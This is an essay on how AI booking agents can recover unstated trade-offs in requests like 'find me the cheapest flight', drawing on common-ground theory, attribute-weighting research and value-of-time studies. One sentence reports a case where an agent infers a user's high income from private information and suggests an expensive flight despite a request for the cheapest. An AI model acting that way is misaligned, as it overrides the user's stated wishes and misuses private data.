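# Shared defaults and personal weights: how an agent can recover the trade-offs a goal leaves unstated

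## What a request for a cheap flight leaves unsaid

A request leaves a trade-off unstated when it names a goal but doesn't say how much of some other good the person would give up for it. Almost every request does this. People who run errands for each other fill in these trade-offs without noticing, and AI agents, programs that use a language model to search, book and buy on someone's behalf, now have to fill them in too. An agent can assume what anyone would want in that situation, or it can try to work out what this particular person wants. Assuming what anyone would want works less well the more people in the same situation differ.

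A traveller who asks an agent to "find me the cheapest flight to Lisbon" cares about more than the fare, although the request taken literally would have the agent accept any delay, discomfort or risk to save one more cent. Nearly everyone shares some of these unstated preferences. No traveller wants the agent to forge a student card for the discount, and hardly anyone wants a 40-hour route that saves $5 over a three-hour one. Travellers differ more on other trade-offs. Some would happily spend two extra hours to save $60, while others would be annoyed to find that an agent had made that choice for them.

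Flight-search sites have had to decide how to weigh price against convenience. Brewin (2013), then a product manager at Google, announced a feature that put "best flights" at the top of the list. These were the flights most people choose, which Google treated as the likeliest to offer the best trade-off between the two. That is a shared default, the limit or weight an agent assumes for anyone in a given situation without knowing anything about the individual. Google later added a second tab, "Cheapest". Fortune (2024) warned that its fares could mean a red-eye, a change of planes or even a change of carrier on the way. Google now lists possible drawbacks, including moving one's own luggage between connecting flights and using different airports in the same city on the way out and back. Travellers can choose between two defaults, both of which exclude fraud, such as using a forged student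 card to get a lower fare.

### Limits, weights and habits

An implicit limit is a point at which a person would want the agent to stop pursuing the goal, or an action the person would rule out, though the request mentions neither. A limit excludes options, so an agent that respects it rejects the forged card without considering how much money it would save.

A weight is a number for how much one attribute, such as price, time or risk, matters to a person relative to the others. It sets a rate of exchange between attributes and doesn't rule out any option by itself. If a slower flight saves $60 but takes two more hours, it saves $30 per extra hour. A traveller who values an hour at $20 would take it, while one who values an hour at $40 would pay for the faster flight.

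The weights can explain why travellers would refuse the 40-hour route, though this too looks like a limit. The route saves $5 in exchange for 37 extra hours, which is less than 14 cents an hour. Travellers' weights could differ tenfold and they would all still refuse. So people can agree almost completely about lopsided trades even when there is a wide spread, meaning that their weights vary a lot in the same situation. The spread starts to matter when the rate on offer falls inside it, as $30 an hour may well do.

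Everyone would rather pay less and, other things equal, arrive sooner; people disagree only about how much each matters. A preference for the window seat is different, because people don't agree on which seat is better. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) offers a way to tell such cases apart. It uses ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes, and compares statistical models that allow people to differ in progressively freer ways. In the most restricted model, everyone values the same end of each scale and people differ only in emphasis. A freer model lets some people value the opposite end, and the freest adds personal reactions to single items that no shared scale predicts. For faces, the model with only differences in emphasis was enough. In one set of attractiveness ratings, only 1.6% of raters had weights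 that pointed against the population's. For artworks, 28% of raters fell on the opposite side from the majority on the scale from abstract to figurative, though that share was much smaller when a different group judged the same works.

The same classification applies to air travel, although none of the above is about it. Price belongs to the first case, so a default gets the direction right and can err only in the amount. The window seat belongs to the second, and avoiding one particular airport because it once lost a suitcase belongs to the third. An agent is unlikely to deduce the last two kinds of preference from common sense, but it can often learn them from a single past booking, and a mistake about them usually does less harm than a wrong weight on time or risk.

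### What the speaker counts on the listener to know

A speaker who leaves something out is relying on the listener to already know it. *Common ground*, a chapter of the psychologist Herbert Clark's *Using Language* (1996), defines a piece of information as common ground in a group when it rests on a shared basis. Everyone in the group must have information that the basis holds, and the basis must indicate to each of them both that the others have that information and the piece of information in question. In Clark's example, he and his son are both looking at a conch shell on a beach, and each is aware that the other is looking, so neither has to mention that it is there.

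Communal common ground is what people assume they share as members of a community, such as a nationality, a trade or the speakers of a language. It includes norms, and scripts such as the usual course of a restaurant meal. Personal common ground comes from experience with each other. Clark compares the first to an encyclopedia and the second to a diary. A ticket clerk who hears the Lisbon request shares only communal common ground with the traveller, which is enough to rule out forged papers. Her husband also shares personal common ground with her. He remembers the night in a Frankfurt terminal after which she swore off late connections, so he has much less to guess when he hears the same seven words.

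Personal weights fit poorly into the knowledge that members of a community share. Clark argues that personality traits are no good as a basis for communal common ground, because people have them to different degrees and they do not place anyone in a community with known conventions. Impatience with layovers seems to be a trait of that kind. One can know that travellers do not forge documents, but the claim that they value an hour at $30 is at best an average.

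Speakers also tend to overestimate how far others share their knowledge and opinions, which Clark describes as the false consensus effect. In one experiment, about half the students at Columbia University could name a picture of General Alexander Haig, and those students thought him much more recognisable than the rest did. Similarly, a traveller who finds it obvious that nobody would change planes to save $60 may leave this out of the request, mistaking a personal preference for a communal one.

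Artificial agents start with very little personal common ground. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that chatbots have no biographies and belong to no communities beyond, roughly, the speakers of a language. An agent that keeps a record of past bookings starts to build some personal common ground with the user. An agent that has only read the user's inbox is more like the spy in one of Clark's examples, who learns as much about Ann as her friend Ben knows without becoming her friend. Such an agent may know the right weight, but a user who is unaware of this was not relying on it when making the request.

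### Four parts of a weight

A little notation keeps the sources of variation apart. Write the weight of person *u* in situation *c* as

w(u,c) = m + s(c) + d(u) + i(u,c)

Here *m* is the average over people and situations, and *s(c)* is the shift everyone makes in situation *c*. The term *d(u)* is person *u*'s stable deviation, which is the same on every trip, and *i(u,c)* is that person's own reaction to that situation, beyond the other terms. The split is unique if *s* averages to zero over situations, *d* averages to zero over people, and *i* averages to zero over situations for each person and over people for each situation.

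The shared default is then m + s(c). The personal deviation, d(u) + i(u,c), is the difference between one person's weight and the shared default for the same situation. The spread is the standard deviation of this difference across people. Averaged over situations, the squared spread is the variance of *d* plus the variance of *i*.

Some invented figures illustrate the terms. Let the weight be the dollar value of an hour of travel time, with an average of $30. Suppose people value their time less on holiday, so that *s* is −$10, and more before a meeting, so that *s* is +$10. Tom hates airports on every trip, so his *d* is +$15. Ines has a *d* of zero. She has only ten days of leave a year, so her *i* is +$15 on holiday, but she works contentedly in departure lounges, so her *i* is −$15 before a meeting.

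| Value of one hour | Holiday | Meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Shared default | $20 | $40 |
| Tom | $35 | $55 |
| Ines | $35 | $25 |

If all of them could take a slow flight that saves $30 per hour lost, an agent using the default would book it for the holiday and decline it before the meeting. Those choices would be wrong for Tom on holiday but right before his meeting. They would be wrong for Ines both times, even though her average weight equals everyone's average. The agent could learn Tom's deviation from the default on one trip and use it on the next, but learning how Ines behaves at work would mislead it about her holidays.

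*Personas Are Not People (2026)*, a paper on simulated populations, similarly divides behaviour into a person's stable attributes, an identity that the situation brings out, and the situation itself. It separates the response that everyone shares in a situation from the response that depends on the person, which is the distinction between *s(c)* and *i(u,c)*.

Real services already vary their defaults with *s(c)*. Skyscanner uses a ranking model that learns the best trade-off between price and convenience for each flight search, instead of applying one rate to all of them. Guessing at *d(u)* is riskier. *Et Tu, Brute? (2026)* describes a case in which an agent infers from private information that its user has a high income and suggests an expensive flight, although the user asked for the cheapest.

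### The context-dependence objection

According to the context-dependence objection, implicit limits depend so much on circumstances that an agent cannot reconstruct them from a request. The objection has its roots in an example from the philosopher John Searle, which Recanati (2002) discusses in *The limits of expressibility*. A customer orders a steak with fried potatoes and takes for granted that it will not be delivered to his house, put in his pockets, or encased in concrete. Any utterance rests on indefinitely many such assumptions, and a strange enough situation changes what would count as fulfilling it. The customer cannot write all the assumptions into the order, because every added clause brings in more.

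Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, show how the same difficulty arises for machines. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will ignore a vase that turns up in its path, while a hired person will walk round it. But they also call human norms "highly variable and deeply contextual", and they list cases where the right action may change. The carrier may be unable to finish in time without knocking the vase over, the boxes may hold equipment for trauma patients, or the vase may be sacred and the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods. They still want machines that can read a community's norms as the hired person does. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, answers the blunter objection that preferences are too unstable and context-dependent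 to train a model on. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly steady, while others, such as urgency and tolerance for risk, should vary with context, and that a system should treat the two differently.

The vase cases mostly vary *s(c)*. Any sensible carrier in the room with the trauma equipment would sacrifice the vase. The sacred vase does change the people, but it changes a whole community at once, so that community still has a shared default. The steak is similar, in that a waiter never asks about concrete but does ask how the customer would like it cooked. Shared defaults survive however large *s(c)* is, because a default can vary with the situation. An objector has to show that *d(u)* or *i(u,c)* is large. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents (2026)* observes that preferences vary across situations within the same user, but this isn't enough,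 because it would be true whether everyone varied in step or everyone varied like Ines.

The objector can fairly reply that a default that depends on the situation is useful only if the agent knows the situation, and the agent can't tell from "find me the cheapest flight to Lisbon" whether the trip is for a holiday or a funeral. But that is a fact about the trip, which the agent could learn from a calendar or by asking one question, and once it knows, the same default works for everyone.

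*From Correctness to Preference (2026)*, a paper on training agents for individual users, includes a theorem that makes this requirement more exact. Suppose an agent can answer a query with one of two courses of action, and *z* is the probability that a given user prefers the first. If the agent must treat all users alike, the share it satisfies is at most the larger of the average *z* and one minus that average. If it knows its users, it can satisfy the average of the larger of *z* and 1 − *z*, which is never less. For example, if half of all travellers prefer the slow flight with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, the uniform agent satisfies 50% of them and the informed one 90%. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, both agents satisfy 75%. The two groups still differ, but both tend to prefer the slow flight, so personal knowledge doesn't improve this choice.

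### Defaults or divergence

Those who trust defaults think that users share most of the requirements they leave unstated. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, test agents on requirements that users expect but never state. Experts screened the scenarios for authors' idiosyncrasies, so the test covers shared requirements by design. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends shared standards on principle, arguing that a general-purpose assistant should answer to the ideal of a good assistant rather than to one individual's preferences. Evidence that people differ would not directly refute that position, though a good human assistant does learn an employer's preferences, such as how they feel about layovers.

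Gârbacea takes the other side. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, a model that follows the average serves the 40% badly, and someone in the minority on several such questions is badly served on all of them. Yet Gârbacea would keep the standards on factual accuracy, safety and harm to third parties the same for everyone. The two sides agree more about limits than their papers' titles suggest, and mostly disagree about weights.

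The case for defaults is stronger if people who face the same fully described situation set the same limits, and if an agent that already knows the situation predicts choices hardly any better after learning who is choosing. Evidence for divergence would be that people in one situation split over the trade-offs that actually come up, and that each person's departure from the default recurs. A single odd choice may be a whim. Ines's slow flight to a meeting could reflect a large *i(u,c)* or a bad night's sleep, and it would take a second trip of the same kind to begin to show which.

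## What a wrong weight costs

If an agent assumes the wrong weights for a traveller, the error does harm only when it changes which flight the agent picks. The harm is how much less the traveller values that flight than the best flight under the right weights. In the 1970s, decision psychologists disagreed about how large this difference usually is. Some thought it too small to justify measuring weights at all.

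### The case for ignoring weights

The best-known statement of that view is *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). It draws on studies in which people or formulas predicted an outcome, such as a student's grades, from several measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. A linear model multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results. Dawes compared people's predictions with those of models that used the best-fitting weights, equal weights, or weights that were random except for their direction, so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour. The figures below, from three of the studies, are correlations between prediction and outcome.

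| Outcome | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| First-year grades | .33 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Later faculty ratings | .19 | .39 | .48 | .54 |

Random weights beat the average judge every time, and equal weights did better still. The last column overstates how well the fitted weights predict, because it scores them on the same cases used to fit them. On fresh cases they scored only .57 for grades and .38 for faculty ratings, less than equal weights did. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" for the wide region around the best weights where other weights do almost as well. On this view, the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add".

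The reason is arithmetical. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives the formula for two attributes. Scale them to have equal variance, let *r* be the correlation between them across the options, and let a person's true weights be *w* and 1 − *w*. The scores that equal weights produce then correlate with the true scores by

√[(1 + r)/2] ÷ √[1 − 2(1 − r)w(1 − w)]

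If *r* is zero or positive, this never falls below .71, however unequal the true weights are. With *r* at zero and one attribute three times as important as the other, it is .89. If cheap flights also tended to be fast, the good flights would be good on both counts, and any mixture of the two scores would rank them near the top.

### Why a choice brings the weights back

McClelland accepts the formula but argues that real decisions hardly ever meet its condition. Test scores and college grades correlate positively among applicants to graduate school, but an admissions committee doesn't need weights to prefer an applicant who is strong on both to one who is weak on both. It needs them to judge an applicant with high scores and poor grades, or the reverse.

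One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Nobody would choose a flight that costs more and takes longer than another on the list, whatever their weights, so an agent can delete it. If one remaining flight is cheaper than another, it must also be slower, because otherwise it would dominate the other. The ranking of the remaining flights by price is therefore the exact reverse of their ranking by speed.

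The ordinary correlation also depends on how the options are spaced. McClelland estimates it to be between about −.7 and −1 in typical choices with two attributes. If the correlation is −.93 and the true weights are .75 and .25, equal weights account for only 12.4% of the variation in the person's own evaluations.

Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, show the reversal with eight imaginary cars, each with random scores on four attributes. Every pair of attributes correlates positively across all eight cars, but among the four that are not dominated, the second attribute correlates −.89 with the third and −.62 with the fourth. For a buyer whose true weights are .4, .4, .1 and .1, the best car is worth 78.7, but choosing with equal weights gives one worth 65.1, a loss of 17.3%.

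The example also counts against correlation as a measure. For the four cars, the scores from equal weights correlate .90 with the buyer's true scores, yet the buyer still ends up with the wrong car. Dawes defends correlation because it reflects ranks, and a committee filling its places from the top of a list needs a good ranking. But a traveller takes only one flight, so accuracy about the rest of the list doesn't help if the top choice is wrong.

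### The share of the best attainable utility

McClelland's own measure evaluates only the option that someone ends up with, as a share of the best attainable utility. It divides the value of the option that the assumed weights select by the value of the option that the true weights would have selected, using the person's true weights to value both.

In his main example, the non-dominated options fill an arc, x² + y² = 1. For the flight to Lisbon, let *x* be the score for price and *y* the score for time, each running from 0 at the worst to 1 at the best. Suppose fares run from $400 down to $100 and journeys from 13 hours down to three. With weights of .75 on price and .25 on time, saving $300 matters three times as much as saving ten hours, so an hour is worth $10. Equal weights make it worth $30, and the reversed weights $90.

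For a traveller whose true weights are .75 and .25, the results are as follows.

| Assumed weights (price, time) | Flight selected | Scores (price, time) | Value to the traveller | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .75, .25 | $115, 9.8 hours | .95, .32 | .79 | 100% |
| .5, .5 | $188, 5.9 hours | .71, .71 | .71 | 89% |
| .25, .75 | $305, 3.5 hours | .32, .95 | .47 | 60% |

(With McClelland's rounded figures, the middle share is 90%.) Weights can be off by a good deal, short of being reversed, and still give a good result. When the true weight on an attribute is .25, any estimate from .1 to .4 delivers at least 95% of the best result. For this traveller, that range corresponds to valuing an hour at anywhere from about $3 to $20. An agent that ignored time and booked the cheapest flight on the arc would also deliver 95%, which is more than equal weights deliver.

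The reason is geometrical. If each pair of weights is drawn as an arrow from the origin, the share on this arc is the cosine of the angle between the true arrow and the assumed one. The cosine barely changes near zero degrees, so an error of 10 degrees loses only 1.5%, while an error of 53 degrees, the angle between .75/.25 and its reverse, loses 40%. Dawes's flat maximum remains after the dominated options are removed, but it is narrow enough that an assumed weight can fall outside it.

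### Steeper and gentler trade-offs

The arc is one member of a family of curves, xᵃ + yᵃ = 1, which McClelland uses to represent trade-offs of different severity. When *a* is close to 1, a gain on one attribute costs almost as much on the other, and a compromise flight is mediocre on both. When *a* is 8, there is a flight that scores .92 on both price and time. McClelland's formula gives these shares for true weights of .75 on price and .25 on time:

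| Assumed weights | Steep (a = 1.1) | Moderate (a = 2) | Gentle (a = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 71% | 89% | 98% |
| Reversed | 33% | 60% | 92% |
| All on price | 100% | 95% | 80% |

When the trade-off is steep, the best flight is at one end of the list or the other, so an agent needs to know almost nothing except which attribute matters more. With a gentle trade-off, even reversed weights select a good flight, and the worst mistake in the table is to ignore time altogether, because saving the last few dollars then adds many hours.

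McClelland expects moderate trade-offs to be the most common in practice, and neither shortcut is safe for them. On the arc, equal weights lose 10% or more when one true weight is below .25. Putting all the weight on the more important attribute loses 10% or more when both true weights are between .33 and .67.

### One default for a divided population

McClelland considers a single decision maker; the calculation here is new but uses the same arc. Suppose half of all travellers have weights of .75 on price and .25 on time, and the other half have the reverse, so that an hour is worth $10 to the first group and $90 to the second. An agent that knows nothing about the individual has to choose one flight for everybody. If it assumes equal weights, which value an hour at $30, everyone gets 89% of the value of their best flight. If it adopts one group's weights, that group gets 100% and the other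 gets 60%, an average of 80%. With an even split, equal weights are therefore better both on average and for the worst-off group, even though no traveller values an hour at $30.

The majority's weights do better on average than the compromise once the majority exceeds about 74% of travellers. If 90% belong to the first group, that group's weights deliver 96% on average, against 89% for the compromise, though the minority gets only 60%. *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* (2018) argues more generally for using averages, because the worst case gives an improbable set of preferences as much influence as a common one. An agent's designer may still care about the worst case, particularly if the same people are repeatedly in the minority.

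The severity of the trade-off also matters. The compromise gives everyone 98% on the gentle curve but 71% on the steep one, so there is little reason to find out each person's weights when the curve is gentle.

Measuring losses as shares also gives both groups equal weight, which measuring them in dollars doesn't. The compromise's 11% loss is $33 for a traveller who values an hour at $10 and $100 for one who values it at $90, an average of about $67. If the agent booked the $305 flight for everyone, the first group would lose $126 each and the second nothing, an average of $63. So the fast flight is slightly better than the compromise if a dollar counts the same whoever loses it, but clearly worse if each person's loss counts as a share of what that person could have had. We can't tell from the arithmetic which comparison is right.

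The dilemma is much milder if the agent may return more than one flight. Returning one flight for each group would give everyone 100%, which is roughly what Google's two tabs do. In *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases*, Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues (2010) use the same measure as McClelland and call a user "x% happy" with a list if its best entry gives them x% of the value of their best option in the database. They prove that when two attributes matter and users' values are additive, some list of ten options leaves everyone at least 90% happy, however large the database and whatever the weights. In their experiments with two attributes, ten options left everyone at least 99% happy.

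*Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models, which developers can tune to different balances of, for example, helpfulness and harmlessness. A model tuned for one set of weights is often nearly the best for many others. The paper's method finds a small set of models that contains a near-best one for every weighting, and the largest set reported for each of the four tasks has three to six models. A model's behaviour does not always change in proportion to the weights. In one example with two objectives, a model with equal weights gave almost the same answer as one with all its weight on safety, while a model with weights of about .7 and .3 gave an answer different from those at both extremes.

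An agent that books on its own must still pick one flight from the list, unless it first asks which group the traveller belongs to.

### What a default has to get right

An agent can remove dominated options without knowing any weights, so it can do this even for a stranger. It works best with few attributes. Fasolo, McClelland and Todd (2005), in *Escaping the Tyranny of Choice*, simulated choices among 21 options. With six conflicting attributes, an average of 95% of the options were non-dominated, so removing the dominated ones left about 20. With six attributes that tended to agree, about seven were left.

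Once dominated options are removed, a default mainly has to get the order of importance right. Stillwell and Edwards report a simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options, five attributes and true weights in the proportions 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Among the 100 non-dominated options, scores from equal weights correlated only .514 with the true scores. Scores from weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which are in the right order but far from the true proportions, correlated .959. Fasolo and colleagues found that when weights were unequal, choosing on the most important attribute alone came within 10% of the best, even when the attributes conflicted. When the true weights were equal, a chooser had to consider five of the six attributes.

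In applied studies, knowing the order of the weights is usually most of what an agent needs, though the exact numbers can still help. McClelland describes a comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes, treating a Californian automobile club's weights as the true ones. Equal weights selected a car worth 13% less than the best, while weights based only on the rank of each attribute selected the best one. In one of the three cases that Stillwell and Edwards discuss, a set of desegregation plans for Los Angeles schools, every method, including equal weights, put the same plan first, so the case doesn't favor any method for picking the best plan. In another, a choice among six hypothetical nuclear waste sites, one way of turning ranks into weights reproduced the true order of the sites less well than equal weights did. A later simulation, *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence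 of response error*, added random error to people's judgments of their own weights and found that judgments of the ratios between weights sometimes still beat rank orders.

Which attribute matters most to a traveller also depends on the options listed. In the Lisbon example, the fares differ by $300 and the journeys by ten hours, so a traveller puts price first if an hour is worth less than $30 to them. If the fares differed by only $60, the threshold would be $6, and a traveller who values an hour at $10 would put time first. An agent therefore can't store "cares most about price" as a permanent fact about a traveller. It has to compare an assumed value of time with the price of each hour saved. Getting the order wrong does little harm if the weights are nearly even. On the arc, mistaking .45 and .55 for .55 and .45 loses 2%. The loss is large when the agent puts most of the weight on the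 attribute that matters least to the traveller, and how often a single default would do that depends on the measured spread in the value of time.

### When the list is short

McClelland's percentages rest on two main assumptions. The first is that value is additive, so enough of one good always makes up for a lack of another. This fails for someone who must be in Lisbon by six, because no weight on time can represent that implicit limit. The second is that there are enough options to fill the curve. A small error in the weights then moves the choice to a neighbouring flight that is almost as good, but a short list may not include one.

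Dawes and McClelland both discuss a case that shows the difference. In the 1970s Denver's police wanted new handgun ammunition, and the city's policymakers could not agree on how to weigh a bullet's power to stop an attacker against the injury it caused. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman suggested equal weights, and the city accepted the bullet that came out best. Dawes considers this a success because the new bullet stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them. But since the new bullet was better in both respects, the city didn't need weights to decide to replace the old one, only to choose among the possible replacements.

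Of the 80 bullets on the list, McClelland finds that only three could rank first under any additive weighting. With each attribute scaled from 0 to 1, they score (1, 0), (.28, .86) and (0, 1) on stopping power and avoiding injury. If the true weights are .7 on stopping power and .3 on avoiding injury, the first bullet is best, with a total score of .70. An agent that weights the two equally would choose the second, which scores .45 under the true weights, or 65% of the best.

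The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. McClelland measures the share from zero, so the loss here is 35%. Fasolo and colleagues measure from the worst option on the list, so the same mistake is a 61% loss. Their 10% is therefore a stricter standard than 10% on McClelland's measure.

On the scales used for Lisbon, three flights with the same scores would cost $100 for 13 hours, $316 for 4.4 hours and $400 for three hours. An agent would book the first if it assumed that an hour was worth less than about $25, the second if it assumed $25 to $60, and the third if it assumed more than $60. A traveller who values an hour at $13 loses nothing if the agent assumes $25, but loses 35% if it assumes $26. The loss stays at 35% for assumptions up to $59, then rises to 57% just above $60.

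For a real list, McClelland advises skipping the idealised curves and calculating the shares directly. An agent can do the same before it books a flight. It takes the range of weights a traveller in this situation might plausibly have, finds the best flight for each, and works out what each of those flights would be worth to someone with the other weights. If the same flight is best for every weight, the agent can book it without learning more about the traveller. Otherwise, the calculation shows how much value the traveller would lose if the agent guessed wrong.

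## How much travellers differ in what they will pay to save time

Governments put a price on travellers' time because a new road or runway mostly produces saved hours. They usually settle on a single figure. WOSU (2020) reported that a US government formula from 1997 values an hour of personal travel at half of what a typical household earns in an hour, or about $14 in 2020. A booking agent could use such a figure as its shared default. How often it would then book the wrong flight depends on how widely travellers vary around that figure. Economists can estimate that variation from the same kind of data as the figure itself.

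### How choices reveal weights

In a choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between options whose attributes the researcher varies, so they don't have to say what an hour is worth to them. Moleman, Kroesen and colleagues showed 1,211 Dutch air travellers nine sets of three flights to New York or Singapore in *The Importance of Direct Routes for Air Travel Itinerary Choices* (2024). One set included an eight-hour nonstop flight for €1,000 and an 11-hour flight with a layover for €600. The flights also differed in frequency, distance to the airport and chance of delay. Choosing the nonstop flight shows only that its combined advantages were worth the extra €400 to that traveller, but researchers can work out how much each attribute counts from thousands of such choices.

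A logit model turns the choices into weights. It gives each flight a score, V, which is the weighted sum of its attributes, and treats everything else that affects the choice as random. The probability that a traveller chooses flight *j* is then

P(j) = exp(V_j) ÷ Σ exp(V_k)

where the sum runs over all the flights on offer. Between two flights, a score that is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and a score that is higher by 3 wins 95%. The researcher looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Dividing the weight on an hour by the weight on a euro gives the value of an hour in euros.

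An ordinary logit gives everyone the same weights, so it has to put all disagreement between travellers down to chance. In a mixed logit, as *Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit* (2018) describes it, weights vary across people but stay constant over one person's choices. The model assumes that the weights come from a distribution, often a bell curve, and estimates its mean and standard deviation. If β stands for one person's weights and f(β) for their distribution, the probability of that person's whole sequence of choices is

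P = ∫ L(β) f(β) dβ

where L(β) is the product of the logit probabilities of the separate choices. Repeated choices allow the model to tell taste from chance. Suppose travellers split evenly between a cheap flight and a fast one. They may all be indifferent, or half of them may always want the cheap flight. One choice from each person can't distinguish these cases, but nine can, because an indifferent traveller would pick the cheap flight nine times running only about once in 500 attempts.

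A latent class model is a coarser alternative. It sorts people into a few groups and gives everyone in a group the same weights.

### Air travellers

Moleman and colleagues used a latent class model with two groups. The table shows what each would pay to avoid a drawback.

| Drawback | Time-sensitive (32%) | Price-sensitive (68%) |
|---|---|---|
| An hour of travel | €201 | €71 |
| Extra cost if that hour is a layover | €164 | €37 |
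| Having to connect at all | €306 | €28 |

Travellers in the sample value an hour at €113 on average, with a standard deviation of €61. These values are probably too high, since people spend imaginary money freely, and Moleman and colleagues say that such experiments commonly overestimate willingness to pay. The sample was also 90% male. The ratio between the groups is more informative. The groups weight an hour of travel almost identically, but a euro counts three times as much for the price-sensitive group. These travellers seem to dislike long journeys about equally and to differ in how much they mind paying.

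Observable facts about travellers only loosely predict which group they belong to. Among those who fly mainly for business, 63% are time-sensitive, compared with 21% of the rest. Based on these shares, the main reason for flying explains about 16% of the variance in the value of an hour. The time-sensitive share rises from 8% at low incomes to 40% at high ones, and is only 42% even among travellers whose employer pays the whole fare.

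An older American study, *Modeling demographic and unobserved heterogeneity in air passengers' sensitivity to service attributes* (Warburg, Bhat and Adler, 2006), seems to point the other way. It used a 2001 survey in which business travellers compared their last real itinerary with ten computer-generated alternatives. On average they would pay $36 to shorten the flight by an hour and $76 to avoid a connection. In a mixed logit without traveller characteristics, the weight on flight time varied significantly between travellers. Once the model included characteristics such as gender, industry, checked bags and how often the person flew, that variation was no longer distinguishable from zero. The weights on punctuality, connections and the journey to the airport still varied.

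But Warburg and colleagues allowed the weight on the fare to vary only with observed facts, such as income for those who paid for themselves. Two travellers with the same observed facts therefore had to have the same weight. This assumption rules out the kind of difference that separates the Dutch groups, so the American result doesn't show that a traveller's profile is enough to predict how much they will pay to save an hour.

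### People who pay for the ride

*Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2024) uses choices people made with their own money on Liftago, a Prague app on which nearby taxi drivers bid for each ride. The data cover 1.9 million requests from 113,916 customers between 2016 and 2018. Customers see an average of 2.8 offers per request and often have to choose between a cheaper car and one that will arrive sooner. A mixed logit model, which let the weights on price and waiting both vary between customers, estimated that they would pay an average of $14.05 to wait an hour less.

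Around that average, customers who cared little about price and a lot about waiting valued an hour at $22.76, while those with the opposite priorities valued it at $4.91. Income may explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Buchholz and colleagues had no data on individual customers' incomes. An earlier draft, *The Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2020), cites a review by the economist Kenneth Small in which the value of time rises less than proportionally with income, with elasticities of 0.5 to 0.9. At those rates, incomes would have to differ more than fivefold to explain the whole gap.

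In the largest American study, *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020), the ride-hailing company Lyft randomly varied prices and waiting times for customers across US cities. The average value of time, from more than 14 million observations, was about $19 an hour, which the paper equates with the median after-tax wage. Time was worth 10% more on weekdays than at weekends, 20% more in downtowns than in suburbs and 50% more in rush hour, according to UChicago News' *For Lyft users, time is money—now, we know how much*. These averages are useful for setting a default, but they don't show how much riders in the same situation differ.

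### Differences between trips and differences between people

The Lyft percentages look like estimates of *s(c)*, the shift that everyone makes in a given situation. They may also partly reflect *d(u)*, the stable deviations of individuals, because different people ride in rush hour and on Sunday afternoons.

Comparing business and leisure travel makes it even harder to tell differences between people from differences between situations. Landau, Gosling and colleagues found in *Measuring Air Carrier Passengers Values of Time* that air passengers' values differ by trip purpose, which suggests a large *s(c)*. But the Dutch survey classified people by their main reason for flying, so its gap between business and other travellers is between different people, and some of it may persist when the business travellers go on holiday. To separate the two terms, a researcher has to observe the same person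 in several situations.

In their 2020 draft, Buchholz and colleagues used the Prague records to split the variance in a closely related measure, the value of an hour at a given place and time of day. Differences between people accounted for 78% of the variance, places for 10% and times of day for 9%, while 4% was unexplained. If these figures are taken at face value, a default that adjusted perfectly for place and hour would capture about a fifth of the variance, and nearly all the rest would be *d(u)*.

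There are two reasons to be cautious about the 78%. The underlying model sets the weight on waiting by adding a personal term to terms for place and hour, so it can hardly represent someone like Ines, the traveller in the earlier example who values her time highly on holiday and little before a meeting. Few customers rode often enough to appear in every place and at every hour, so Buchholz and colleagues also averaged customers within percentile groups before splitting the variance. The estimates have a standard deviation of about $10 before averaging and about $6 after, so roughly two-thirds of the variance was gone before the split. Some of the lost variance may have been *i(u,c)*, people's own reactions to particular situations.

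The 2024 draft contains one hint of such reactions. Customers who cared little about either price or waiting valued an hour most after midnight, at $19.27, and least in the late afternoon, while the other three groups valued it most around midday. In the 2020 draft, however, this group also peaked around midday, so the difference may come from how the model was fitted. Neither draft measures how urgent a single trip was, because each customer's value is an average over all their rides. There is good evidence that people in one city differ a lot on average, but little evidence about how consistent each person is from trip to trip.

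A default could instead depend on a traveller's country. Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, surveyed 80,000 people in 76 countries on their patience and willingness to take risks with money. Differences between countries accounted for 13.5% of the variance in patience and 9% in risk-taking. Random error in people's answers inflates the variance within countries. Falk and colleagues consider it typical for answers to correlate at 0.5 to 0.6 when the same person repeats the survey. At that level of error, the shares between countries would rise to about 25% and 16%, which still leaves most of the variation within countries.

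### How much of the spread is real

A spread in estimated weights can come from people who weren't paying attention. Someone who never looks at the duration column will seem to place no value on time. Moleman and colleagues repeated one question to catch inconsistent answers and timed the responses. Choosing the nonstop flight every time also counted as a failed check, though a traveller who hates layovers would do the same. They excluded only people who failed several checks, about a quarter of the respondents with international flight experience, but they may still have removed some people who were expressing real preferences.

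A survey can also record what people look at. In *Interactive stated choice surveys*, 462 respondents chose flights on a page built like a booking site. They could sort the tickets and hide attributes, and they used these tools extensively. A researcher can then treat a hidden attribute as one the person ignored, though the person may still care about it.

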